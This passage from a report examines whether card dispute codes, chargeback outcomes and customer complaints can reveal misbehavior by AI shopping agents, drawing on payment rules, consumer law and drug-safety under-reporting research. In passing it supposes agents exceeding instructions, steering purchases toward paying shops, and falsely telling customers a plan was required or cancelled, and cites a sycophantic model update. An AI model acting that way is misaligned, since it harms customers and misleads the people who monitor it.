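Agents could make the second cause more common. Someone who asks an agent to find the cheapest headphones may never see the shop's website, so they may not recognize the name on their statement even if the agent did what they asked. Among disputes over agent purchases, code 10.4 would then group together thefts, forgotten or unrecognized orders, and real misbehavior by agents.

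A rise in agents' mistakes would not stand out in the totals either. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025. If a hypothetical 10,000 of them had been filed because an agent misbehaved, those cases would have been about one in every 10,000 disputes.

### Cardholder-initiated and merchant-initiated payments

Networks also classify the payment itself, before any dispute. FBT Gibbons explains that card rules recognize two classes. In a cardholder-initiated transaction, the customer takes part at the moment of payment. In a merchant-initiated transaction, such as a monthly subscription charge, the merchant charges a stored card with permission the customer gave earlier. The merchant has to link that charge to the original approved payment, using a Trace ID for Mastercard or an Original Transaction Identifier for Visa.

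A customer might tell an agent to buy a certain camera when the price drops below $400. Two weeks later, the agent finds one at a shop the customer has never used and pays for it. The payment is hardly cardholder-initiated, since the customer may be asleep at the time. It isn't merchant-initiated either, because the shop did not start it and has no earlier payment from this customer to link it to. Neither class was made for a third party, such as this agent, that acts for the customer.

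The mismatch can stop the purchase. Many online payments go through 3-D Secure, a system that issuers use to check that the buyer is the cardholder. The issuer's software can examine up to 150 pieces of data, including the device, the location and how the buyer types. According to FBT Gibbons, when an agent pays from a data center with no typing or screen activity, the software treats the payment as suspicious and sends a challenge, such as a passcode by text message. The agent cannot receive it, and the payment times out. A customer whose purchase fails this way has no charge to dispute, so the failure never gets a reason code.

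This problem mostly concerns delegated purchases, though FBT Gibbons presents it as a structural problem for agent purchases in general. A confirmed checkout, such as one through ChatGPT Wallet, fits the cardholder-initiated class reasonably well because the user approves the payment, even though an agent chose the goods.

The industry uses workarounds for delegated purchases. One lets a merchant or payment platform request authentication while the customer is away, if it can point to an earlier approval. Another is an exemption for corporate payments, which was designed for company purchasing rather than personal shopping. Depending on the workaround, the same kind of purchase could appear in payment data as a customer's own order, a merchant's later charge or a corporate payment, so nobody could reliably use this field to find agent purchases.

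Technical standards for agent payments may improve. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, EMVCo, which maintains the specifications behind card payments, has set up a task force to explore how those specifications could support agents. Consultants at Visa have told banks that existing systems can be extended to some agent payments, but that purchases with no person present need new ways to verify what the customer intended.

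### Visa's April 2026 rules on agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's rules for agent purchases to April 18. The main duties fall on the provider, the platform that lets users place orders through an agent.

Goodwin summarizes four of the rules. The provider must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that the rules require identity checks under Visa's specifications for agent payments and the use of a token, a substitute for the card number that Visa can tie to a particular agent.

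TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes some of the rulebook's wording in its newsletter article *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. Visa requires "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. It holds the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

The last clause treats the purchase as the cardholder's own, at least when deciding who is responsible. Its effect on coding is less clear. An issuer that read it strictly might refuse to file a 10.4 dispute over a registered agent's purchase, reasoning that a cardholder cannot deny a payment they are deemed to have made. Complaints about agents exceeding their instructions would then move to family 13 or never become disputes.

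But TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* reports that when a cardholder denies an online purchase, the dispute is still filed under the same condition as before. If so, the clause could change the outcome of these disputes without changing how issuers code them.

Keeping records for 120 days matches the usual period for filing a dispute, but it may be too short for travel, where some cases can start much later. If the 120 days run from the order, a provider could delete the confirmation of a flight booked in January before the customer flies in August and discovers a problem. An order confirmation also shows what the agent bought but not why it chose that item. TinyFish points out that Visa's record-keeping requirements do not cover the agent's reasoning, and that dispute files have no field for the instructions the agent received.

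Spending limits could also change which failures appear in dispute records. FBT Gibbons describes a Visa protocol for agents that rejects a payment before authorization if it goes beyond what the customer allowed. If this works, purchases over a stated budget will become rare among disputes, and the remaining disputes will involve failures that a spending limit cannot catch, such as Goodwin's flight with the one-hour connection. A drop in budget disputes would then be evidence that the limits work, but not that agents had stopped trying to overspend.

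### Mastercard's position

FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents. Mastercard instead handles them through separate programs, including Agent Pay and tokens made for agents. Someone deciding how to treat a disputed agent purchase on a Mastercard would have to reason from the rules about stored cards, authentication and ordinary disputes.

Marqeta, a company that runs card programs for other businesses, lists new values for Mastercard's digital commerce solutions indicators, which are data fields that accompany a payment, in its notice *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026). The values take effect on October 23, 2026. Marqeta gives their purpose as "to better identify programs tied to digital commerce transactions" and does not mention agents. A value could conceivably identify Agent Pay, but the description would fit an ordinary digital wallet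 equally well, so there is no good basis for counting these values as a marker for agent purchases.

Another Mastercard update in the same notice may be more useful. From November 10, issuers must receive additional data on tokenized payments, partly to make every third party involved more visible. An agent's provider could be such a third party, though Marqeta's summary does not name agents there either.

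### A flag for the agent, a code for the complaint

As of early December 2026, neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have a reason code specifically for disputes over purchases made by agents. TinyFish found none in either network's public guides over the summer, including Mastercard's chargeback guide of May 2026, and Chargeflow's guide still reported none in November. The only change to a dispute condition that Marqeta describes for October is Visa's retirement of condition 11.1, which depended on a bulletin of blocked cards.

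Visa says in *Security and Trust* that it assigns "distinct transaction identifiers for agent‑initiated purchases" so that banks can adjust their risk rules. It also creates tokens tied to specific agents. The identifier shows only that an agent took part in the purchase, and it is present whether or not the customer is satisfied. A reason code is added only if someone disputes the purchase, and it records what the issuer alleged.

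An agent flag and a dispute code together do not show that the agent was at fault. Suppose an agent correctly orders shoes in size 9, the shop sends size 7, and the customer disputes the charge. The record would have an agent flag and code 13.3, just as it would if the agent had ordered size 7 by mistake and the issuer had accepted the customer's complaint that the shoes were wrong. A researcher who labeled every flagged 13.3 dispute as agent misbehavior would count the shop's error as the agent's.

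The flag is still useful because it also marks purchases that nobody disputes, so a network could calculate what share of all flagged purchases customers dispute. With the made-up dispute rates used earlier, that would be 60 per 10,000 flagged purchases, compared with 50 per 10,000 for similar purchases that people made themselves. The network could detect the extra 10 without knowing which 10 they were. They might have a cause other than agent misbehavior, such as unfamiliar merchant names, so someone would have to read a sample of the disputes.

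This works only for agents that carry the flag. An agent that opens an ordinary checkout page and pays with a saved card, as Operator did when it bought the eggs, probably looks like its user to the network. Most of the agent orders that Forter counted did not go through a commerce protocol, so unflagged purchases could be common. They would also be counted as human purchases, making the two groups look more alike than they are. Agents that pay in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, can bypass card networks. FBT Gibbons notes that Coinbase's x402, a payment system designed for agents, has no chargebacks, so a bad purchase there would produce neither a flag nor a dispute code.

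US bank transfers already have something close to a code for agents that exceed their instructions. Adyen lists code R10 for customers who say they did not authorize the company to debit their account, and R11 for customers who say the payment did not follow the terms of their authorization. R11 was not written for AI agents, and a bank using a similar code for card purchases would still depend largely on the customer's word. But it would let banks separate customers who say they never authorized a payment from those who say they authorized something different, which is the group where most complaints about agents exceeding their instructions belong.

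## Does the outcome of a dispute show who was at fault?

Someone bears the loss in every dispute, usually the merchant or the customer. If that result showed who was at fault, a researcher could ignore the reason codes and use outcomes as labels, recording misbehavior by the agent when the customer got a refund and none when the merchant won.

A bank handling a dispute only has to decide who pays. In the US, that decision depends partly on the kind of card, because federal law gives debit and credit card customers different grounds for disputing a charge.

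### Debit and credit cards under US law

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account, protects customers against unauthorized transfers. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes the definition of an unauthorized transfer as one that somebody else started without actual authority and that brought the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or login to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission.

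The exclusion applies even if that person does more than the customer allowed. If a customer lends a relative a debit card to buy milk and the relative buys a television instead, the customer is liable for the television. On Goodwin's reading, the law likewise presumes that an AI agent's transfer was authorized if the customer supplied the credentials, even if the agent did something the customer never intended. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) cautions that regulators have not yet applied these definitions to agents. The exclusion also refers to a "person", which software isn't, though the company running the agent might be.

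The customer could try calling the purchase some other kind of error. In the Federal Reserve's compliance newsletter, Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists the errors that count. They include incorrect transfers, transfers missing from a statement and bookkeeping mistakes by the bank, but not wrong or unwanted goods.

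Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, has a similar test for unauthorized use. A charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the person could act for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Billing error resolution* leaves the question of authority to state or other law. Goodwin thinks an agent that exceeded its instructions arguably still meets this test, so a claim of unauthorized use could fail for a credit or debit card. If the claim succeeds, the customer's share of the loss is usually limited to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

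Credit card customers also have the right to dispute charges for goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed. *Billing error resolution* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes unaccepted goods as those not accepted by "the consumer or the consumer's designee". NAFCU, a credit union association, notes in *Disputed Territory* (2020) that Regulation E gives debit customers no such right to recover money for undelivered goods.

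It is unclear how far this helps when the agent made the mistake. CFPB's *How can I get a refund on a product or service* says that a billing error can include a charge for a purchase when "you did not receive what you ordered". A customer who asked the agent for a filter that fits, and received one that does not, would say that this describes their case. The shop would answer that it delivered what the agent ordered. It might even argue that the agent was the customer's "designee" and had accepted the goods, although that word more naturally describes someone who takes in a parcel. Goodwin expects merchants to bear the loss in practice.

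### Europe and the UK

Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. Under Article 72, a bank's record that somebody used the card does not necessarily prove consent. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain equivalent rules. A customer could therefore argue that they consented only to a filter that fits. But customers must also keep their login details safe, so giving them to an agent could count against the claim.

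Under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, UK credit card companies also share liability for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. A shop that accurately described what it sold has done neither. The consumer group Which? says nobody knows yet whether Section 75 or chargeback would cover purchases made within an AI platform.

### One wrong filter, three payments

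Suppose the customer in FBT Gibbons' example of a wrong filter owns an air purifier and expected to pay about $40. The agent spent $80 on a filter that doesn't fit, and the shop shipped what the agent ordered. The agent behaves identically in the three versions below, except in how it pays.

Suppose a customer who paid by debit card tells the bank that they never agreed to the purchase. The bank learns that the customer gave the agent their card details, and it closes the claim as an authorized payment. The bank could still file a chargeback, because the card networks' dispute rules also cover debit cards, but Regulation E would not require it to.

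If the customer paid by credit card, they refuse the parcel and tell the issuer they did not accept the goods. According to the CFPB, they don't have to contact the shop first. The issuer credits the $80 and files a dispute, and the shop decides that $80 isn't worth contesting.

The third agent pays in stablecoins through Coinbase's x402, which has no chargebacks. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze or unwind transfers, but FBT Gibbons explains that most require a request from a court or law enforcement. The customer emails the shop, and the shop refuses a refund.

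| Payment | Result | Record left behind | What the record seems to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | The bank rejects the claim | A closed claim for an authorized payment | The customer was wrong |
| Credit card | The shop loses $80 | A chargeback over the goods | The shop was at fault |
| Stablecoin | The customer loses $80 | A completed transfer and perhaps an email | Nothing went wrong |

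None of these records shows that the agent was at fault, although its mistake caused all three. The outcome can also vary with the bank's policies as well as the card, because many issuers voluntarily protect customers beyond what the law requires.

### Deadlines and small sums

Late complaints fail regardless of their merits. Regulation Z gives customers 60 days to complain, and BankersOnline's *Reg Z. "Billing Error Disputes" 1026.13* tells banks that they most likely owe a later complaint no more than a courtesy letter. A customer who discovers a wrong order after four months could therefore lose the dispute even with a perfect record of the agent's mistake.

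Merchants have deadlines too, and Chargeflow warns that they lose by default if they miss one. Shopify automatically collects evidence for its merchants and submits it on the due date. If two shops with identical orders both neglected a dispute, the one using Shopify could therefore win while the other lost.

Many disputes are also too small to contest. If a merchant had a 40% chance (a made-up figure) of winning back Fowler's $31.43 for the eggs, contesting the dispute would be worth about $12.57 on average, which would cover little of an employee's time. But automation is making small disputes cheaper to contest. Chargeflow, an automated service, takes 25% of what it recovers and nothing if the merchant loses. In April 2026, Visa announced a tool that writes merchants' responses with generative AI and predicts their chances of winning. If merchants contest mainly the disputes that software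 predicts they will win, their win rate will rise even if agents behave as before.

A large increase in disputes could push outcomes the other way. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* reports the Consumer Bankers Association's warning that widespread mistakes by agents could overwhelm the dispute system. (Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it has reason to spread the warning.) Overwhelmed banks would presumably write off more small claims, and more customers would get their money back without anyone examining what the agent did.

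### Refunds before a dispute

Some complaints end before they become formal disputes. Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution automatically applies rules that a merchant sets in advance, such as refunding any claim under $50, so nobody weighs evidence. Chargeflow sells a service that automatically refunds customers when a bank sends an alert about a complaint, and the company claims this stops up to 90% of chargebacks.

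Card networks penalize merchants with too many disputes, so merchants have good reason to refund even doubtful claims. In the US, a merchant reaches Visa's standard threshold when it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and their combined number is at least 1.5% of its settled online sales. Disputes over agents' mistakes count like any others. Chargeflow gives the hypothetical example of a merchant whose customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders. If agents placed a fifth of its orders and customers disputed 6% of those, the overall rate would reach 1.68%. A merchant close to the limit might refund the $80 filter regardless of who chose it.

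A change in how chargebacks are counted can add these refunds to the data or remove them. Shopify's *Updated Chargeback Rate Calculation* announced that from January 28, 2026 the company would count claims settled through Rapid Dispute Resolution in merchants' chargeback rates. A merchant that used the service heavily would have seen its rate jump that day with no change in its orders or customers. Shopify lets merchants separate these claims from other chargebacks, so a researcher with access to their reports could correct for the change.

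### Proof of consent

Merchants that contest a dispute mostly have to prove that the customer agreed to the purchase. According to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*, they need proof for each order, built from the customer's delegation to the agent, the approved cart and the agent's identity. A merchant with this proof could defeat a truthful complaint that the agent bought the wrong filter, because evidence that the customer permitted the purchase doesn't show that the agent chose the right item.

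The same problem affects Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0, which since October 24 has counted a customer's earlier purchases at more than one merchant. A longer purchase history makes it less likely that a thief placed the order, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent followed instructions.

A merchant can also lose a dispute when the agent did what the customer asked. Merchants usually show that an order came from the customer's device and location. When an agent runs in a data center, those details belong to the agent's provider, so a merchant with no other records may lack convincing evidence. If the same agent pays with a token through a card network's agent program, Chargeflow expects the issuer to bear the loss from a fraud claim. The merchant would then keep its money because of the payment method.

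Outcomes could therefore add very little information. With the made-up rates used earlier, 10 of every 60 disputes over agent purchases (17%) involve agent misbehavior. Suppose merchants lose 60% of ordinary disputes and 80% of misbehavior disputes. They would lose 38 disputes, 8 of which (21%) involve misbehavior. If good consent records meant that merchants lost only 40% of misbehavior disputes, they would lose 34 disputes, 4 of which (12%) involve misbehavior. A lost dispute would then be slightly less likely to involve misbehavior than disputes overall.

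The bank's reasons would be more useful than the outcome. Since March 2026, merchants who use Shopify's payment service have been able to download issuer memos, when banks supply them, that give the bank's reason for opening a dispute or deciding it for the cardholder (Shopify, *Issuer memos now available for disputes*, 2026). A note that the customer's AI assistant ordered the wrong size would be much more informative than the word "lost", although the bank would probably be repeating what the customer told it.

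### How common is first-party misuse?

Outcomes might still be useful if researchers could estimate how many disputes come from customers who made or accepted the charge. The available figures don't provide a good estimate. Mastercard puts fraudulent chargebacks at around 45%, but it sells dispute services. So does Visa, which blamed "fraudulent disputes and administrative inefficiencies" for billions in avoidable costs in the same announcement that introduced six dispute tools.

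One figure in Visa's announcement has a clear method. The company counted disputes in its own transaction data and found 35% more in 2025 than in 2019. But it didn't say what share were first-party misuse, and a count of disputes can't show which customers were honest. Chargeflow cites a forecast by Mastercard and Datos Insights that chargebacks of all kinds will cost $46.1 billion in 2029, up from $36.9 billion in 2026.

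Merchant wins are a poor measure of customer misuse because merchants can also win when an agent misbehaved. If Fowler had disputed the eggs, Instacart might well have won, and an analyst who counted wins as misuse would have misclassified a truthful customer. This error grows as agents buy without asking more often. Investigating what happened in a random sample of disputes, including those that merchants never contested, would give a better estimate.

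### American Express and Shopify

American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection on April 14, 2026, as a benefit it would introduce "in the future". Its publication *The next generation of commerce* limits the benefit to US credit cards that American Express issues itself. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a statement of what the customer wanted, authenticated by the customer. If the purchase deviates from that statement, American Express will cover the full amount and other reasonable charges, but the customer must first try to return the goods.

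The person with the wrong filter would probably qualify if the statement named the purifier's model and a $50 limit. Someone who asked for the "best" filter might not, because the company may refuse claims where the customer's wishes are subjective or impossible to verify. An agent could choose equally badly for both customers, and only one would be paid.

These claims could still produce better labels than ordinary disputes. American Express would have the customer's recorded instructions and, as issuer, network and acquirer, could see all sides of the payment. One weakness is that it would receive the instructions through the agent. If the customer asks for a quiet filter and the agent drops "quiet" from the statement, a hurried customer may approve it anyway, and a noisy filter would then match the approved statement.

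American Express also has commercial reasons to be generous with claims. Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, asked the company's head of innovation, Luke Gebb, what covering these errors would cost. Gebb replied that agents will improve and that confident customers will spend more on the network. The company might therefore approve doubtful claims to build confidence. Approving claims could also reduce chargebacks against merchants, although American Express doesn't explain in its announcement how it will treat them.

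Shopify's new evidence for agent orders, which PYMNTS reported in November, helps merchants. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) describes a change Shopify made on September 28 that lets an agent working inside a shopper's browser fill in the checkout and place the order once the shopper agrees. If merchants can send banks a record of that agreement, they should win more disputes from customers who deny approving a purchase. Their losses on agent orders would then fall after November 25 even if the agents made just as many mistakes. A researcher using lost disputes as labels for agent mistakes would wrongly conclude that the agents had improved.

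### Who should pay?

The parties disagree about who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a November conference for making AI providers bear the loss, and that panelists also examined how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated. By contrast, under the terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which launched the same month, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, according to Chargeflow. Visa's rules hold the cardholder responsible, while ordinary dispute procedures often make the merchant pay.

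*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". On that view, a customer who lets an agent spend up to $100 has not accepted every purchase below $100. The agent itself can't compensate anyone, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing US law cannot hold an AI wallet responsible.

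The case for charging providers is that they design the agents and can fix them, whereas a shop may not have chosen to accept agents. McSaveney found no documented way for Shopify merchants to turn the new checkout off. The main objection is that customers could make the provider pay for purchases they simply regret. Providers might respond by making agents confirm every detail, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

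Lawmakers have not settled who is liable when a consumer disputes an agent's purchase. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, would let consumers choose to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those meeting set limits such as a maximum price, or none. Chargeflow notes that the act would not determine who pays for a chargeback. In the US, Goodwin expects courts to decide disputes between users and providers case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

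Regulators may concentrate on banks because they have authority over them. A note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, makes this point about New York's financial regulator. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents use their accounts. If California forced banks to absorb those losses, more customers would win their claims, including customers whose agents had done what they asked.

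Making providers pay would tie financial liability more closely to the agent's behavior, but it could also make the labels less trustworthy, because the companies that hold the agent logs would have a financial reason to interpret them in the agent's favor.

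## Who reports a problem, and who stays silent?

Suppose a customer asks an agent to order a vacuum cleaner. The agent orders the right one, but at checkout it also accepts an $8-a-month protection plan that the customer didn't ask for. For this to be recorded as agent misbehavior, the customer has to notice the charge, connect it with the agent, decide that $8 a month is worth the trouble and work out whom to tell. Then a company or agency has to accept the complaint. Some cases will be lost at each step.

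The reporting rate is the share of affected people who report a problem. Nobody appears to have measured it for AI agents. Measuring it requires a second count of the mistakes that doesn't rely on complaints. Researchers have made such counts most often in drug safety.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Health systems rely heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median estimate was that 94% had not been reported to one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

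Severity helped less than one might expect. Among studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

Other estimates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada's monitoring program had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. The same review cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. According to *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, the reporting center for the Spanish region of Valencia had received reports of about 27% of the cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, that followed a COVID-19 vaccination.

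These rates differ so much for serious illnesses that multiplying complaints about agents by a standard factor would be a mistake. The 94% probably doesn't carry over to card disputes, because a customer who disputes a charge may get money back, while a doctor who reports a reaction just gets paperwork. It is quite believable that 94% of people would say nothing about the $8 plan, but it would be surprising for an unwanted $900 laptop.

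### Noticing the problem and blaming the agent

The customer might first see the charge for the protection plan on a statement a month later, under the name of an unfamiliar insurer. Customers are less likely to notice the charge if their agent makes forty purchases a month than if it makes two.

Reports of drug side effects may have a similar problem. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,022 voluntary reports to a German medical commission with 2,215 cases that trained staff had found in four emergency departments. People aged 80 or over made up 27.3% of the emergency cases but only 10.8% of the voluntary reports. The emergency patients took a median of seven drugs, compared with two in the voluntary reports. A side effect is presumably harder to recognize when any of seven drugs, or old age,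 could be the cause. But the reporting form didn't require a list of the patient's other drugs, which explains some of the gap in drug counts, and emergency departments see sicker people.

A customer who does notice the plan may blame the shop for slipping it into the order. The shop then receives a complaint about its checkout that doesn't mention an agent.

Customers may also blame an AI agent for problems it didn't cause. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints*, Ma and Deng (2026) used data from large US companies, Reddit posts and two controlled experiments. They found that companies' AI innovation made consumers feel more threatened and complain more, especially when the AI was in a product that customers could see. The threats they discuss include job losses and lost privacy, which have little to do with a wrong order. But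 a shopping agent is highly visible, so some customers will probably blame it when a warehouse packs the wrong box.

### Deciding whether to bother

*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report adverse drug reactions. Ten found that patients didn't recognize the reaction, or didn't know that they could report it or how. In six, patients thought that reporting was too much work or kept putting it off. In the studies that gave figures, only 3.7% to 17.1% of patients gave reasons of this kind, though people may be reluctant to admit them to a researcher. Six studies, including some of the same ones, found complacency, such as a belief that any drug on the market must be safe.

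Whether customers report an agent's purchase depends largely on the amount. Many who found the $8 plan would cancel it without disputing the first payment. The insurer's records would then show an ordinary cancellation.

### Finding someone to accept the complaint

The customer could complain about the plan to the shop, the insurer, the agent's provider or the bank. Six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, warned in September that consumers are unsure "who they will need to go to if things go wrong", and worry about agents buying the wrong thing or spending too much (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026).

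The banks want a rule requiring disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do. Banks have an interest in this because they would rather not absorb losses they can't explain, but both measures would also make complaints easier to interpret.

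Some customers will conclude that nobody would help them. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank is telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. A customer who sees this message may not call, even with a valid claim. Others will call, and the bank will turn them away without filing a dispute.

Acceptance doesn't guarantee a useful record either. Graeff and colleagues cite a study that rated only 12.7% of drug reaction reports as well documented.

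### Income, race and education

In the review by Costa and colleagues, all three studies that linked education to reporting found that better-educated patients were more likely to report. One study found the same for people with higher incomes, and one found it for people in cities. The results for age conflicted.

Begley and Purnanandam (2021), in *Color and Credit*, found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received more complaints about retail banks from areas with lower incomes, less education and larger minority populations. They attribute this to worse service in those areas, but a complaint count alone can't distinguish worse treatment from a greater willingness to complain.

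In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2020) compared victims with complainants in consumer protection cases where investigators knew who the victims were. Heavily minority communities complained less relative to their number of victims. If that holds for banking, the differences that Begley and Purnanandam found understate how much worse the service was in those communities.

Cities have a similar problem with residents' reports of fallen trees and broken streetlights. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) found that residents of some neighborhoods in New York and Chicago reported comparable problems much faster than residents of others, and that the differences followed socioeconomic lines. Repairs therefore come later in neighborhoods where residents take longer to report problems.

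Agent complaints would probably have the same skew, and payment methods could add to it. Debit card customers have weaker rights than credit card customers, so they are less likely to successfully dispute the same wrong order. A developer who prioritized fixes by number of complaints might then improve flight bookings long before grocery orders paid for by debit card.

### Waves of complaints

Publicity can suddenly raise the reporting rate. Graeff and colleagues cite a study of reports about hormonal contraceptives before and after media coverage of their possible psychiatric effects. The share of reports submitted by patients rose from 23.5% to 98.6%. Anxiety and depression rose from 10.6% to 38.8% of reports, and sexual dysfunction from 6.9% to 47.3%. The pills had presumably not changed, though some of the new reports may have been accurate, from women who had not previously connected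 their symptoms with the drug. Anyone reading only the totals would have thought the drug had suddenly become dangerous.

New products also attract extra reports. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described a peak in reports about two years after a drug's approval. Rule changes affect the number of reports too. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that growth in the European database seems to come mainly from non-serious reports by the public after a legal change in 2012. AI agents get new versions every few months, and their dispute rules change nearly as often, so their complaint counts may never stabilize.

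A wave of complaints can still alert a developer to a problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the updated model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release, and it reversed the update about a week after the complaints began.

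Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was ideal for social media because it seemed to affect everyone and the examples were often funny or alarming. Flaws that affect few users or make dull posts don't spread this way. People are more likely to post a video about an agent that orders 200 rolls of toilet paper than about one that always picks the second-cheapest brand.

Companies that are paid to file complaints can also increase the number of complaints. In the US, credit repair companies challenge entries on customers' credit reports for a fee, often using template letters. Credit reporting accounted for more than four-fifths of the complaints that the CFPB received in 2024, although the total doesn't show how many came from such companies. A similar business could easily develop around agent purchases, since a claim that "the AI did it" is hard to disprove. It would add to the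 first-party misuse that merchants already complain about.

AI also helps people write complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that it had contributed to about 18% of the text in financial complaints by late 2024. This could help people who find forms difficult, and so reduce the skew towards the well educated. But the customer's account is often the only part of a complaint that mentions an agent. If an AI system turns "it bought the wrong one" into a confident paragraph about unauthorized autonomous conduct, the longer account may give the labeler less information.

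Customers may eventually ask the agent that made the mistake to file the complaint. That would take almost no effort, but they would be relying on the agent to describe its own error accurately.

### Harm that produces no dispute

Even a customer who complained about every problem they noticed would miss some kinds of agent misbehavior.

An agent might choose a $46 set of sheets when the same set was available elsewhere for $41. The customer likes the sheets and never sees the other price. If this happened in a million purchases, customers would lose $5 million, and there might not be a single complaint. One case could be a mistake, but a consistent preference for shops that pay the agent's provider would be much more serious, and only a comparison of many purchases could reveal it. The six banks raised a related risk, that agents could steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections.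 Disputes would then be less likely to succeed, or impossible if the agent paid in stablecoins.

An agent's false reports to a customer can redirect a complaint or prevent it. If the agent says that the shop required the protection plan, an angry customer will complain about the shop, and a researcher will probably label the case as a merchant's failure. If the agent says that it has cancelled the plan, the customer may stop checking until the dispute deadline has passed.

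The user's bank rarely hears about losses to other people, like the lost place on the gym waitlist. Suppose an agent books tables at four restaurants and cancels three of them an hour before dinner. Three restaurants are left with empty tables, but the user has no reason to complain. The restaurants could complain, but they may not know that an agent made the bookings.

Much of what agents do involves no payment. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta promotes Muse for sending emails and managing calendars as well as booking travel. If an agent sends a tactless email to a landlord or deletes an appointment, the user has no charge to dispute and at most files a support ticket.

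### JPMorgan's block

A bank can also keep agent purchases out of the records by refusing to process them. Hong reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Later that month, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the largest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login.

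JPMorgan also blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given them the card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report of November 13. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

The block may well protect customers. But an agent that tries to buy something nobody wanted has misbehaved just as much if the bank declines the card as if the purchase goes through, and after a decline the customer has no charge to dispute. If the customer switches to a Citigroup card, the agent's next mistake goes into Citigroup's records, and a comparison of banks could make JPMorgan's customers appear to have better agents.

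The block presumably stops only agents that JPMorgan can recognize. An agent that looks like a person at an ordinary checkout might get through, and then the bank's remaining agent disputes would mostly look like disputes over human purchases. PYMNTS reports that Stripe gets agent purchases through with a one-time virtual card, but merchants say that the card counts as a commercial card. A researcher looking for consumer purchases might leave out purchases made with it.

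The gap may be temporary. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the bank was in talks with technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards. If the talks succeed, disputes over agent purchases on those cards could jump simply because there would be more purchases to dispute.

### Which mistakes would dominate the records

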